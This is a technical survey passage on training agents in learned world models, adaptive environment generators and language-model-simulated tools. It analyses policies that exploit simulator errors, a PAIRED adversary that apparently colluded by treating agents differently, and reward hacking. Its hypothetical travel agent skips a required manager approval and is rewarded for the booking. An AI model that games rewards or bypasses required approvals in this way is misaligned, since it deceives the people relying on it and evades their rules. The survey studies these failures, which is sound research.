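The same study contains the clearest evidence against relying on retraining alone. Before Kieto added the anchor, two runs of the full loop, including retraining, repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six policy updates. Rewards in the imagined game were not a useful warning sign. In the real games, kills and deaths both fell and matches ran to the time limit, because the policy was learning not to fight. Kieto attributes this to the combination of a penalty for dying and a model that gave too much reward for safely collected experience points, which made avoiding danger look rewarding.

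The policy was also collecting experience points in its real games, so new recordings presumably contradicted the excessive rewards the model predicted for them throughout. These recordings did not change the model soon enough to prevent the collapse. The self-correction argument implies that an exploited error will eventually disappear, but it sets no limit on how much the policy can deteriorate first.

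The anchor, a saved copy of the policy with the best record in real games so far, limits that damage. Training penalizes the current policy for moving away from the anchor. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ.

A new policy must pass two tests to replace the anchor. It must first match the anchor's score in the 60 radiant games that follow every update. It then plays 300 games on each side from fresh starting conditions, and becomes the new anchor if it wins at least nine more radiant games than the old anchor. If three evaluations in a row fall to half the anchor's wins, training restarts from the anchor.

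Nine games is about one standard error, so a policy that is no better will sometimes pass by luck. Kieto therefore reports results from separate games, where the final anchor won 70%, compared with 74% in the games used to select it. With the anchor and without the penalty for dying, the run never needed a restart, and the anchor changed four times in 69 updates. In single runs that tested each change separately, removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and adding an anchor prevented it.

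The model also failed to learn some of what was in its new data. The collector supplied 7,490 games played by successive versions of the policy. After training on them, the model still predicted only 42% as many hero deaths as occurred and 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly freeze an enemy), with almost none of the stuns at the right moment. The policy's play reflects these errors. It advances too far, dying 3.3 times for every kill, and a stun precedes only 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied network.

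Kieto infers that a policy can become competent only at the parts of a game that its world model represents well. The evidence is a correlation, and Kieto points out that the policy already played in much the same way before the loop began. The failure matters for the self-correction argument whatever its effect on the policy, because the model did not learn events that were in the data. The study does not establish whether the 660,000-parameter network was too small or whether its training gave rare events too little weight.

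The loop also needed a lot of real experience. The project used about 46,000 real games, more than a robot could play, and some 38,000 of the loop's games were used to choose between policies rather than to correct the model.

### Refitting a robot's world model once

Developers retrain the world model far less often when the agent is a robot. *WoVR* trains vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its world model is a video generator that shows what the cameras would see after a given movement. The typical failure is a hallucinated grasp, in which the generated video shows the gripper picking up the object, but the same movements on the real robot leave it on the table. A separate network judges success from the generated images, so it rewards the failed grasp.

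The system uses a simple method to start some imagined attempts near critical moments. For each task, the developers choose a time based on when the initial policy usually approaches failure. The generator receives the first image of a recorded attempt, which fixes the layout of the scene, and four images from just before the chosen time.

The developers refit the world model once. They train the first version on 1,500 recorded attempts by the initial policy, and the policy then practises inside it. The changed policy makes another 1,000 attempts. The developers refit the model on these and continue training the policy in the new version. During the first stage, success in the imagined environment kept rising while success in the target environment lagged behind. After the refit, the two were closer.

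The main test uses LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks in a conventional physics simulator, as the target environment. Policies trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5% of the time on average before reinforcement learning. Each method then used 2,500 attempts in the target environment for each group of ten tasks. *WoVR* reached 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for WMPO, which trains policies in a fixed video model, and 44.6% for reinforcement learning directly in the target environment, without a world model.

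The lead over WMPO combines the effects of a different video generator, the choice of starting points and the refit. An ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, separates them on two of the four groups of tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 attempts by the initial policy | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 attempts by the initial policy | 77.5% |
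| 1,500 attempts by the initial policy, then 1,000 by the changed policy | 82.5% |
| The same, but with no starts near critical moments | 79.7% |

The versions that scored 77.5% and 82.5% both use 2,500 attempts but differ in which policy made the last thousand. The score was five points higher when the changed policy made them than when the initial policy did, while adding a thousand attempts by the initial policy raised the score by only 1.7 points. The direction of the effect fits the self-correction argument, but its size is modest, since 27.5 points of the total 32.5-point gain came without any refitting. The table gives no error margins, so the five points are only a rough estimate.

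#### Failures as training data

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for a physical robot arm and shows more directly what a model can learn from a policy's own attempts. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each type of task, such as scooping nuts, opening a book or wiping a whiteboard. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained video model on these attempts, mixing in its original training data to preserve its general knowledge, and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. The policy then learned to imitate the real successes and the imagined attempts that a vision-language model judged successful.

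Guo and colleagues tested the video model by replaying recorded movements in it, using 50 clips in which the robot touched an object. The robot had succeeded in 30 of these interactions and failed in 20. A version of the model trained on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. Training it on the policy's own attempts as well reduced that number to one, though the number of real successes shown as failures rose from two to four. Experts rarely fail, so a model trained on their demonstrations has little basis for predicting failure. A policy's own attempts provide examples of failure, as long as developers keep the unsuccessful ones.

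The robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the two rounds. Adding imagined attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, so most of the improvement came from imitating real successes. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy in the model without first refitting the model, so they did not measure how refitting affected the robot's performance.

*WoVR+* extends WoVR and inherits its design, but it is less informative on this point. In its main test on physical robots, *WoVR+* collected 120 attempts per task, trained the world model once and then improved the policy for 50 updates without collecting more data. Average success on six tasks rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, but a good world model could explain all of that gain without any retraining.

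The same work shows a way to limit errors without correcting them. In a four-stage task of packing a phone into a box, imagined attempts that ran from the beginning increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Starting the imagined attempts from recorded images of the beginning of each stage, and practising all stages equally, raised success on the physical robot from 30% to 75%, with 20 trials per policy.

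### World models for text agents

For an agent that works through text, a world model is usually a language model that predicts the next web page or a tool's reply. Systems differ in how they feed it real data. WebEvolver retrains its page-predicting model in rounds on the agent's successful trajectories. Using only successes makes it harder to correct the model's errors. If the agent exploits an error in the model and then fails on the real site, the failed trajectory would expose the error, but WebEvolver discards it.

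DynaWeb, another system for web agents, trains the policy by reinforcement learning on predicted pages and mixes in recorded expert trajectories. These trajectories add real data directly to the policy's training, which keeps it partly tied to pages that exist. But they don't show what would have happened if the agent had tried its exploit.

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the tightest loop, with a world model that predicts only one step ahead. The agent drafts an action, the model predicts the result, and the agent keeps or revises its draft. The agent then acts in the actual environment, and the true result helps to train the model. Errors can't compound over a long imagined trajectory, and every action produces a real observation against which to check a prediction.

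The loop also uses a gate, which decides during training whether the agent receives the model's prediction or the real next state, so that poor early predictions do not mislead it. The share of predictions that pass the gate rises as training proceeds. The world model also has a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself that is given the true result. At each word of the model's own prediction, the teacher indicates how probable each possible next word should have been, which gives the model more to learn from than the correct answer alone.

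Liu and colleagues measured how well the model predicts only the facts that an action changes. With a four-billion-parameter language model, the average score over four benchmarks was 44.9% after ordinary training on examples, 76.0% after training on the agent's own transitions, and 85.4% with the full method, which adds a teacher and other components. Most of the improvement thus came from the agent's own experience. On a benchmark of household tasks, freezing the world model after its initial training reduced the score by 26.9 points, and by 29.1 points with a larger language model.

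The agents improved too. With the smaller language model, average task success was 60.2%, compared with 51.5% for the best rival, which uses a fixed world model. With the larger one, the lead shrank to 72.1% against 69.5%. But the paper reports only prediction accuracy for the test that froze the world model, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from retraining. As the ten-hero game showed, a world model can become much more accurate while the agent's policy improves more modestly.

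### Searching for the model's worst errors

In all these loops, the data come from a policy that is trying to succeed, which is why the walking robot never discovers that short strides are safe. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the model through a game against an opponent that looks for mistakes. In the earlier notation, J(π; T) is the return of policy π in the target environment and J(π; T′) its return in the model. The opponent picks the policy for which the two differ most, and the developers pick the model that makes this largest difference as small as possible:

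min over T′ of max over π of |J(π; T) − J(π; T′)|.

The absolute value makes underestimates count as much as overestimates. Once the robot's model learns the true risk of long strides, its error for that policy is zero. For short strides, the model predicts 4.26 when the true value is 10. The opponent therefore chooses short strides, and retraining on the resulting data corrects the model.

This objective also changes what a model of limited size should learn. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A model trained for accurate prediction may use much of its capacity on the static, leaving less for events that matter. The static does not affect any policy's return, so a model trained through the game can ignore it.

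If the game reduces the largest difference to ε, no reversal can be larger than ε, for the same reason as within the safe horizon.

Searching through all possible policies is impractical, so Dann and colleagues also analyse a simpler game. A second network, the critic, tries to distinguish the model's predicted next states from real ones, and the model learns to fool it. With an ideal critic and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest difference in return is at most

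γκd / (1 − γ).

Here d is the average probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over the training data. The coverage constant κ is the largest ratio, over all policies and situations, of a policy's visit count for a situation to that situation's share of the data.

At γ = 0.9, visit counts add up to 10, so κ is at least 10. With an average error of 1%, the bound is at best 0.9, out of a maximum return of 10. The simulation lemma gave a similar bound of 0.83, but it required the 1% error to hold in every situation rather than only on average. Poor coverage makes the bound here much looser. If some policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, κ is at least 500 and the bound rises to at least 45, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 10. If the data lack a situation altogether, there is no guarantee.

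To improve coverage, Dann and colleagues train an agent whose reward at each step in the target environment is the size of the model's error there. Ordinary reinforcement learning then leads the agent to where the model is most wrong, and the data it collects there go into the next refit. They prove that the highest return such an agent can achieve, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the difference between any policy's return in the model and its return in the target environment. The constant depends on how sharply predicted returns change between similar states.

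The theorem implies that the model is safe if the error-seeking agent earns a small return, but a large return does not show that the model is unsafe, because the errors may hardly affect any policy's score. The method also needs access to the target environment, where a robot searching for its model's worst mistakes would spend its time in the situations its developers understand least. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

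### Repair from human preferences

Sometimes nobody can safely try the exploit. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting the model without new experience by asking people to compare two imagined trajectories and choose the more realistic one. People who could not demonstrate a task may still notice that a trajectory is unrealistic, for example when an object passes through a wall.

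The wording of the question can change which attempt a person chooses. Suppose a world model lets an agent pass through a maze wall and reach the exit in three steps, while the route around the wall takes seven. A person asked which attempt is better might choose the shorter one and so reinforce the exploit, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

Each answer then adjusts the model. Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to trajectory σ, found by adding the logarithms for its individual steps. The method treats the probability that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

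1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))).

Training changes the world model so that this formula fits the answers, which makes realistic transitions more probable and unrealistic ones less so. Companies use the same formula to train chatbots from human preferences, but they use it to adjust a reward function instead of a world model's predictions.

Each comparison provides little information. Starting from scratch, the method needed about a million comparisons to become about as accurate as a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW reduces the number needed by training several models on the same data, finding the situations where their predictions disagree, and collecting comparisons mostly of trajectories that start there.

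In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 comparisons with RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number with randomly chosen starting points raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the pretrained model, but random comparisons made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random comparisons can overwrite predictions that were already right, in which case the repair would introduce new errors.

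These results come with no formal guarantee, and a program with access to the true rules answered the questions in place of people. The experiments measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the model's predictions, but did not test whether a policy trained in the repaired model performed better in the target environment. RENEW finds errors through disagreement between models, so it is unlikely to generate a question about a false rule that all the models have learned from the same data.

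## Environment generators that respond to the agent's performance

An environment generator usually changes the levels in which the agent trains, such as mazes, racetracks or obstacle courses, but keeps the rules that determine how the simulated environment responds to the agent's actions. Refitting a world model changes those rules. The agent learns nothing from trivial or impossible levels, so a generator needs a way to score levels, and much of the research on generators concerns what that score should be.

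### Three mazes and three scores

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gave this problem its usual name, unsupervised environment design. Developers leave some settings of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses them to suit the current policy. The simplest algorithm, domain randomization, instead picks the settings at random, regardless of the agent.

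In each of three example mazes, an agent earns 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for failing. The trivial maze has its exit next to the start, and the agent always reaches it. In the learnable maze, the agent reaches the exit on 30% of its attempts, although a better policy would reach it every time. In the impossible maze, walls surround the exit.

If developers reward the generator when the agent fails, an approach called minimax training, it learns to build the impossible maze. If they reward it when the agent succeeds, it learns to build the trivial one. Regret avoids both outcomes. It is the return of the best possible policy in a level, minus the return of the current policy:

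Regret(π, λ) = max over π* of J(π*; λ) − J(π; λ)

Here λ is the level and J(π; λ) is the expected return of policy π in it.

| Maze | Current return | Best possible return | Score for failure | Score for success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Learnable | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Only the learnable maze has positive regret, because no policy does better than the agent's current one in the trivial maze or the impossible maze.

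The choice of score also affects which policy training produces. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two levels, the second of which no policy can solve. One policy scores 0 in both levels, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The first policy is useless, but it ranks higher when policies are judged by their worst result. In another example, a steady policy scores 75 in each of five levels, which counts as success, while a second policy scores 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth. Training on random levels favours the second policy because its average is higher, at 80, even though it fails one level. Other policies can score 100 in the fifth level, so the second policy's regret there is 100, while the steady policy's regret never exceeds 25.

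Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every outcome is clearly either a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret does too. But regret depends on the best possible return in each level, which developers do not normally know, so practical systems have to estimate it or do without it.

### POET: thresholds in place of regret

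*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), describes an influential early system that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, starting from flat ground and adding gaps, stumps and rough terrain. POET keeps a growing collection of courses and pairs each with its own agent. Each agent trains on its course by an evolutionary method, which tries small random changes to the agent's neural network and moves towards those that score better.

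From time to time, POET copies existing courses and mutates the copies, for example by widening a gap. A mutated course can join the collection only if an existing agent's score on it falls between a lower and an upper limit (the "minimal criterion"). A score below the lower limit suggests that the course is too hard to learn from, and a score above the upper limit suggests that it is too easy.

POET took the idea from minimal criterion coevolution, an earlier method that kept a maze only if at least one current agent could solve it. Wang and colleagues point out that this rejects a maze that no current agent can solve, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training. POET can keep such a level because an agent earns a partial score for completing part of a course.

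POET also tests agents on one another's courses. If an agent from elsewhere outperforms the one already training on a course, a copy of it takes over and continues training there. These transfers were essential to POET's results. POET produced and solved courses that agents could not learn from scratch or through a sequence of courses leading directly to the target. Sometimes agents gained the skills they lacked from a course that seemed unrelated.

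Dennis and colleagues note that people have to choose POET's thresholds by hand, and that POET uses much of its computation to generate courses, test agents on them and discard them. A threshold that works for a walker's score also doesn't help people choose one for a maze. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimization.

### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

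Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, has three learned parts. The protagonist is the agent the developers want to train. The antagonist attempts the same levels. The generator, which they call the adversary, builds the levels. After several attempts by each agent, the estimated regret is

the antagonist's best return − the protagonist's average return.

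Training rewards the generator for making this difference large. In the trivial maze both agents score 1, and in the impossible maze both score 0, so the generator gets no reward for either. In the learnable maze, the difference is 0.7 as soon as the antagonist gets out once.

This estimate also favours levels that are only slightly too hard for the protagonist, provided the agents earn more for finishing quickly. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the exit after M steps earned 1 − 0.9M/T, where T was the maximum number of steps. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps earns 0.91, and one that needs 200 earns 0.28. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, the generator earns more from the one the antagonist can finish in 25 steps. Once the protagonist has mastered that maze, the generator has to find a harder one.

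The generator placed the agent, the exit and up to 50 blocks on a grid with 13 × 13 free squares. The mazes began with few blocks and short routes and became more complex as training went on. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze across five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 10% for minimax training and 0% for random mazes. On a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded 18% of the time and the other agents never did.

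PAIRED's results depended heavily on how the generator built its mazes. When the generator chose the contents of the grid square by square, the agents learned to solve only routes of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained generator produced mostly impossible mazes. These all have zero regret, so they would have given the generator no indication of how to change.

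Theory also guarantees the protagonist the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium and the generator and antagonist, working as a team, do the best they can against the protagonist. When Dennis and colleagues tried regret estimates that prevented this teamwork, for example by letting whichever agent was ahead serve as the antagonist, the results got worse.

### The collusion case

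A team rewarded for widening the gap between two scores can do so without finding a useful level. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues published an example from an attempt by Dennis and colleagues, separate from the original maze experiment, to apply PAIRED to a simulated robot learning to move. The adversary changed the resistance of the robot's joints while the agent was controlling the robot.

Training failed. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the difference between the two agents' scores, and training rewarded both the adversary and the antagonist for that difference.

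Suppose the two agents are equally skilled, and each scores 100 with loose joints and 20 with stiff ones. If the adversary loosens the joints for the antagonist and stiffens them for the protagonist, the estimated regret is 80. But the antagonist would also have scored 20 with stiff joints, so the difference is not evidence of a weakness in the protagonist. The difference in scores estimates regret only when both agents face the same conditions.

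The researchers did not fully determine how the adversary distinguished the agents. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once the two policies had begun to visit different states, the adversary may have been able to tell from the robot's current state which one was in control. It could then have learned to apply strong forces in states typical of the protagonist. They add that the antagonist might have learned to return to states the adversary could recognize. That would be close to steering, but nobody has shown that it happened. None of this requires a plan or communication between the networks, because ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that widens the gap.

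Several features of the design made this possible. The adversary acted during the episode, so it could respond to what an agent was doing, and it could treat the two agents differently. Its reward came from the gap, with no check on how the gap arose. If the suggested explanation is right, the adversary also needed information about the robot's state.

In the published experiments, the adversary could not single out the protagonist. In the maze experiment, it finished each maze before either agent moved, and both agents received the same maze. The 2020 paper also includes an experiment with a one-legged hopping robot, in which the adversary applied forces during the episode. It observed only the time step, and both agents received the same forces. Either restriction would have been enough to stop it from targeting the protagonist. PAIRED kept the hopper task feasible, whereas an unrestricted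 minimax adversary drove the agent's reward to zero.

### Replaying levels instead of inventing them

Even when both agents get identical levels, a generator can drift towards levels that happen to suit the antagonist. When Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) applied PAIRED to a car-racing game in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the generator settled on simple tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly.

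Prioritized level replay is an alternative to PAIRED that uses no antagonist and no learned generator. A program creates levels at random, scores each one based on the agent's attempts at it, and stores the highest-scoring levels. The agent often replays these levels, and the program updates their scores as the agent improves. This selection process replaces PAIRED's trained generator, so no second network is rewarded for the agent's failures.

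One of the scores, MaxMC, replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved in the level, and subtracts the return the agent's value network predicts. If those predictions are accurate, it gives the three mazes the same scores as true regret: 0, 0.7 and 0. But it gives 0 to a solvable maze that the agent has never solved, where the true regret is 1.

Counterintuitively, the robust version by Jiang and colleagues trains the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still attempts each new random level, but only so that the program can score it. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share q of training uses unselected levels, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium may exceed the smallest achievable value by up to 2q. When q = 0.5, this bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The excess disappears when q = 0, as in the robust version. The theorem does not guarantee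 that training reaches an equilibrium.

In the mazes, both versions of replay did significantly better than PAIRED, with well under 250 million training steps compared with PAIRED's 3 billion. On 20 racetracks modelled on Formula One circuits, the robust version beat the ordinary one while using half as many policy updates. Adding replay to PAIRED improved it considerably on those tracks, but the combination still did worse than training on random tracks. Replay can only select from the levels the random program produces, and in a larger space of levels, useful ones may be too rare to find by chance.

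### Stabilizing a learned generator

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) re-examined the racing failure to see whether they could fix PAIRED itself. Early in training, the generator found tracks that put the protagonist at a disadvantage, and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks became much simpler after about two million steps, but only the antagonist still did well on them. After five million steps, the protagonist could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, even though both had been trained by the same algorithm on the same tracks.

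Unlike in the collusion case, the regret was real, because the round tracks were solvable and the protagonist was failing on them. The generator was producing the kind of levels that maximizing regret is meant to find, but the protagonist did not learn from them, so the generator's objective did not push it toward different levels.

Mediratta and colleagues therefore made the protagonist partly imitate the antagonist. They used a penalty like the one that kept the policy close to its anchor in the ten-hero game, which lets the protagonist learn from an agent that already solves the level. In some tests the antagonist also imitated the protagonist. The generator also tended to settle on a narrow range of levels, so they gave it and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied.

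The table gives average success on 12 unfamiliar mazes, after training in mazes with 25 blocks.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation of the antagonist | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust level replay | 64% |

Imitation helped only when combined with the entropy bonus, but when the number of blocks ranged from 0 to 60, the bonus worked better alone. In the racing game, the best version combined the bonus with imitation in both directions and beat robust level replay by a clear margin. A learned generator can therefore match or beat selection from random levels, but only after tuning that differs between environments.

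### Newer ways to score a level

Several recent systems use learnability instead of regret. Learnability is defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. It is 0 for both the trivial and the impossible maze and 0.21 for the learnable one, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. When rewards are 0 or 1, learnability equals their variance, so it is zero exactly when GRPO provides no learning signal. Some task generators for language models aim for a particular success rate for much the same reason.

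*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, citing a 2024 finding that MaxMC and a related estimate of regret correlate poorly with learnability. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that learnability is zero for every level the agent has not yet solved, including difficult but feasible ones. A generator that strictly follows learnability therefore gives a hard maze the agent has not yet solved the same score as a maze with a walled-off exit. The paper's method trains a classifier to estimate which settings are feasible.

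Measuring a success rate also takes many attempts per level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reduces this number by using the agent's learned value network to estimate the best achievable return. This can identify hard levels that older scores miss but, as the paper acknowledges, it can again give high scores to impossible ones. For example, if the network wrongly predicts a return of 0.8 in the maze with the walled-off exit, that maze can score high although its regret is zero.

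Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much the policy changes when it trains there. The agent attempts the level, and the program makes a provisional update to the policy's parameters, from w to w′. It records the score and then discards the update. The score is

‖w′ − w‖² / α,

the squared distance between the two sets of parameters, divided by the step size α. If g is the direction in which the return in that level rises fastest, a single plain step changes the parameters by αg and raises the return by roughly α‖g‖². That equals the score, so under these assumptions a larger change means greater improvement.

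On unfamiliar mazes, PACE reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the strongest rival. It also led on Craftax, a survival game. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation of the score as motivation, since it assumes single plain steps, which real training does not take. Because the score can't be negative, a noisy update that moves the parameters a long way gets a high score even if it makes the policy worse. The score also ignores the update's effect on performance in other levels.

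### Levels written as code

A generator that places 50 blocks on a grid can only build mazes, while a language model that writes programs can add locked doors, traffic or a different game. With that much choice, the system has to decide what is worth building as well as how hard to make it. *OMNI* (2023) asked a large pretrained model to judge which of the tasks an agent could currently learn were also interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by the agent's rate of progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the idea by having the model write new environments as code, and looked for tasks that were interesting and suited to the agent's current ability.

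In *COvolve*, a language model writes the policies as well as the environments, both as Python programs. The system keeps every policy it has accepted and tests each one in every environment. It then computes a mixture, which assigns each policy a probability so that average success in the worst environment is as high as possible. Suppose one policy succeeds 100% of the time in environment A and 20% in B, and another succeeds 40% of the time in A and 80% in B. Using the first policy a third of the time and the second the rest of the time gives 60% in both, whereas neither policy alone does better than 40% in its worse environment.

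The computed mixture of policies protects old skills while the environments change. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone and 13% for an equal mixture of all policies. These figures are averages of only two runs. On three standard maze tasks, the latest policy and the computed mixture both scored 100%, so those tasks don't show which is better.

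COvolve adds the environment in which this mixture does worst, which amounts to choosing levels by the minimax score from the three-maze example. Used alone, this rule would favour impossible levels. To prevent this, COvolve restricts the language model to helper functions that are written by hand for each domain and keep environments feasible. It proposes regret as a possible replacement for these restrictions. Writing levels as code has therefore widened the range of environments, but telling a hard level from an impossible one remains a problem.

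*SimWorld Studio* checks feasibility separately from difficulty. A rule-based program checks the coding agent's scenes for faults such as overlapping objects, while a vision-language model compares screenshots with the request. In one maze, these checks found five collisions and no clear path, and the coding agent then removed some of the containers that formed the walls. To guarantee a route in navigation tasks, the system picks a start and a goal that are connected on the scene's map of walkable ground.

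The system raises the difficulty when the agent's average success rate passes a threshold. It has eight levels, defined by route length and obstacle density. The agent is a language model that learns by adding rules to its instructions after failures, such as to turn around first if the goal is behind it. On a separate navigation benchmark, it succeeded 90% of the time after training in this loop, compared with 72% after training at a constant level 3 and 50% without training.

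The 18-point gain shows that changing the difficulty helped, but not how much of the gain came from responding to the agent's performance. A preset schedule of increasing difficulty might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the experiment did not include one. It included a condition with random difficulty, but that lacks the steady progression from easy to hard.

### Practice in worlds generated as video

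Other generators produce no code. Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates an interactive scene as video, frame by frame, in response to the user's actions. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent from the same company, built on a Gemini language model, that takes screen images as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse. After training in video games and research environments, the agent could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 scenes unlike anything in its training. The report presents this as a demonstration, without a success rate.

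The developers also had SIMA 2 practise inside Genie 3. The agent trained in urban scenes, with rewards from a Gemini-based model, and the developers held back natural landscapes for testing. This practice forms a feedback loop if the agent's results influence which scenes or tasks come next.

It also combines problems that older generators kept apart. A maze program can misjudge which levels are useful, but it always determines correctly whether a wall blocks the way. A video generator can make both kinds of error, and so can a model that judges success by watching the video. Testing in natural landscapes shows whether skills learned on city streets carry over, but the same world model generates both settings, so an agent that had learned to exploit an error common to all the model's scenes could pass that test too.

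## Language models as simulators, and how they become lenient

A language model can simulate an environment in text. Agents that book travel, answer customers or edit office files work through written messages and tool calls, so a language model can imitate the booking system, website or customer they interact with. Developers need only write a prompt, whereas building a working copy of the real system would take a lot of engineering. But a language model writes whatever is plausible, and the most plausible reply to a well-formed request is often that the request succeeded.

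### One tool call, from request to reward

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Simia-RL. The simulator is o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At each turn, its prompt contains the tool specifications, the format of the tools' replies, one example conversation and the history so far, ending with the agent's latest message. The model then writes the next observation.

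In one published example, the agent calls a tool that looks up an airline customer's profile, but the example conversation in the simulator's prompt contains no such lookup. The simulator uses what it can from the airline's policy and the reservation under discussion, and makes up the rest. It returns an email address, a birth date, a street address in New York and a stored credit card, none of which comes from a customer record. The developers intended this, since their prompt asks for "reasonable results" wherever the example conversation has none.

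The same model, o4-mini, also writes the customer's messages when the agent is waiting for a reply. When the attempt ends, o4-mini receives a different prompt and judges from the whole transcript whether the agent completed the task. This judgment becomes a reward of 1 or 0, which GRPO uses to update the policy.

Suppose an employee wants a $1,400 flight, and company rules require a manager's approval for anything above $1,000. The agent skips the approval and calls the ticketing tool. A real booking system would find no approval on record and return an error. A language model simulating this system has no approval records to check. It may apply the rule if the rule is in its prompt, but it may also write a confirmation with a ticket number, because that usually follows a call of this form. The agent then tells the employee that the flight is booked. The judge sees the confirmation in the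 transcript and awards a score of 1 for a booking that a real system would have rejected.

The judge's prompt for Simia-RL's office tasks includes a warning against accepting the agent's claim to have finished. This helps when the agent claims success without finishing the task, but not when the simulated tool gives the false confirmation.

### Which errors favour the agent

At least four different errors can occur in this example.

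| Error | In the travel example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | The tool confirms a ticket the rules forbid, or refuses one they allow | Lenient or strict |
| Silent change of state | After a valid purchase, the travel budget is back at its old amount, or the ticket has vanished | Lenient or strict |
| Excessive agreement | An employee who needed to fly on Tuesday accepts Thursday, or volunteers a code the agent should have looked up | Lenient |
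| Generous judgment | The judge awards 1 although nobody approved the flight | Lenient |

A policy is hacking the reward when it benefits from a generous judgment, and exploiting the model when it benefits from any of the other three errors.

If invented results and silent changes occur at random, they add only noise. Suppose the simulator turns a share q of failures into successes, whatever the agent does. A policy with a true success rate of p then appears to succeed at a rate of p + (1 − p)q. With q at 10%, true rates of 60% and 20% appear as 64% and 28%. The training signal is weaker, but training still favours the better policy.

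The ranking can change once the agent's behaviour affects q. Suppose the weaker policy phrases its requests so confidently that the simulator reports 60% of its failures as successes, while the better policy gains nothing. The weaker policy then appears to succeed 68% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6), against 60% for the better one, the reversal that defines exploitation.

GRPO gives a lot of weight to a failure that the simulator mistakenly reports as a success. If all eight attempts at a task fail but the simulator reports one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. If two of the eight had actually succeeded and been scored correctly, each would get about +1.73. Training makes the wording of the misjudged attempt more likely. This effect should average out over many tasks if the wording had nothing to do with the error, but if the wording helped cause the error, training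 will keep reinforcing it.

### Where simulators lose track of the state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately language models simulate tools by comparing the models with tools that run as ordinary programs. An agent used these tools while the researchers recorded the stored data before and after every call. They selected 400 calls from 167 environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service.

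For each tool call, a language model received the stored data from before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. This is much easier than the task in Simia-RL, where the simulator has no code to read and has to work out the current state from the conversation. The benchmark also starts each call from the correct state, so errors cannot build up across calls.

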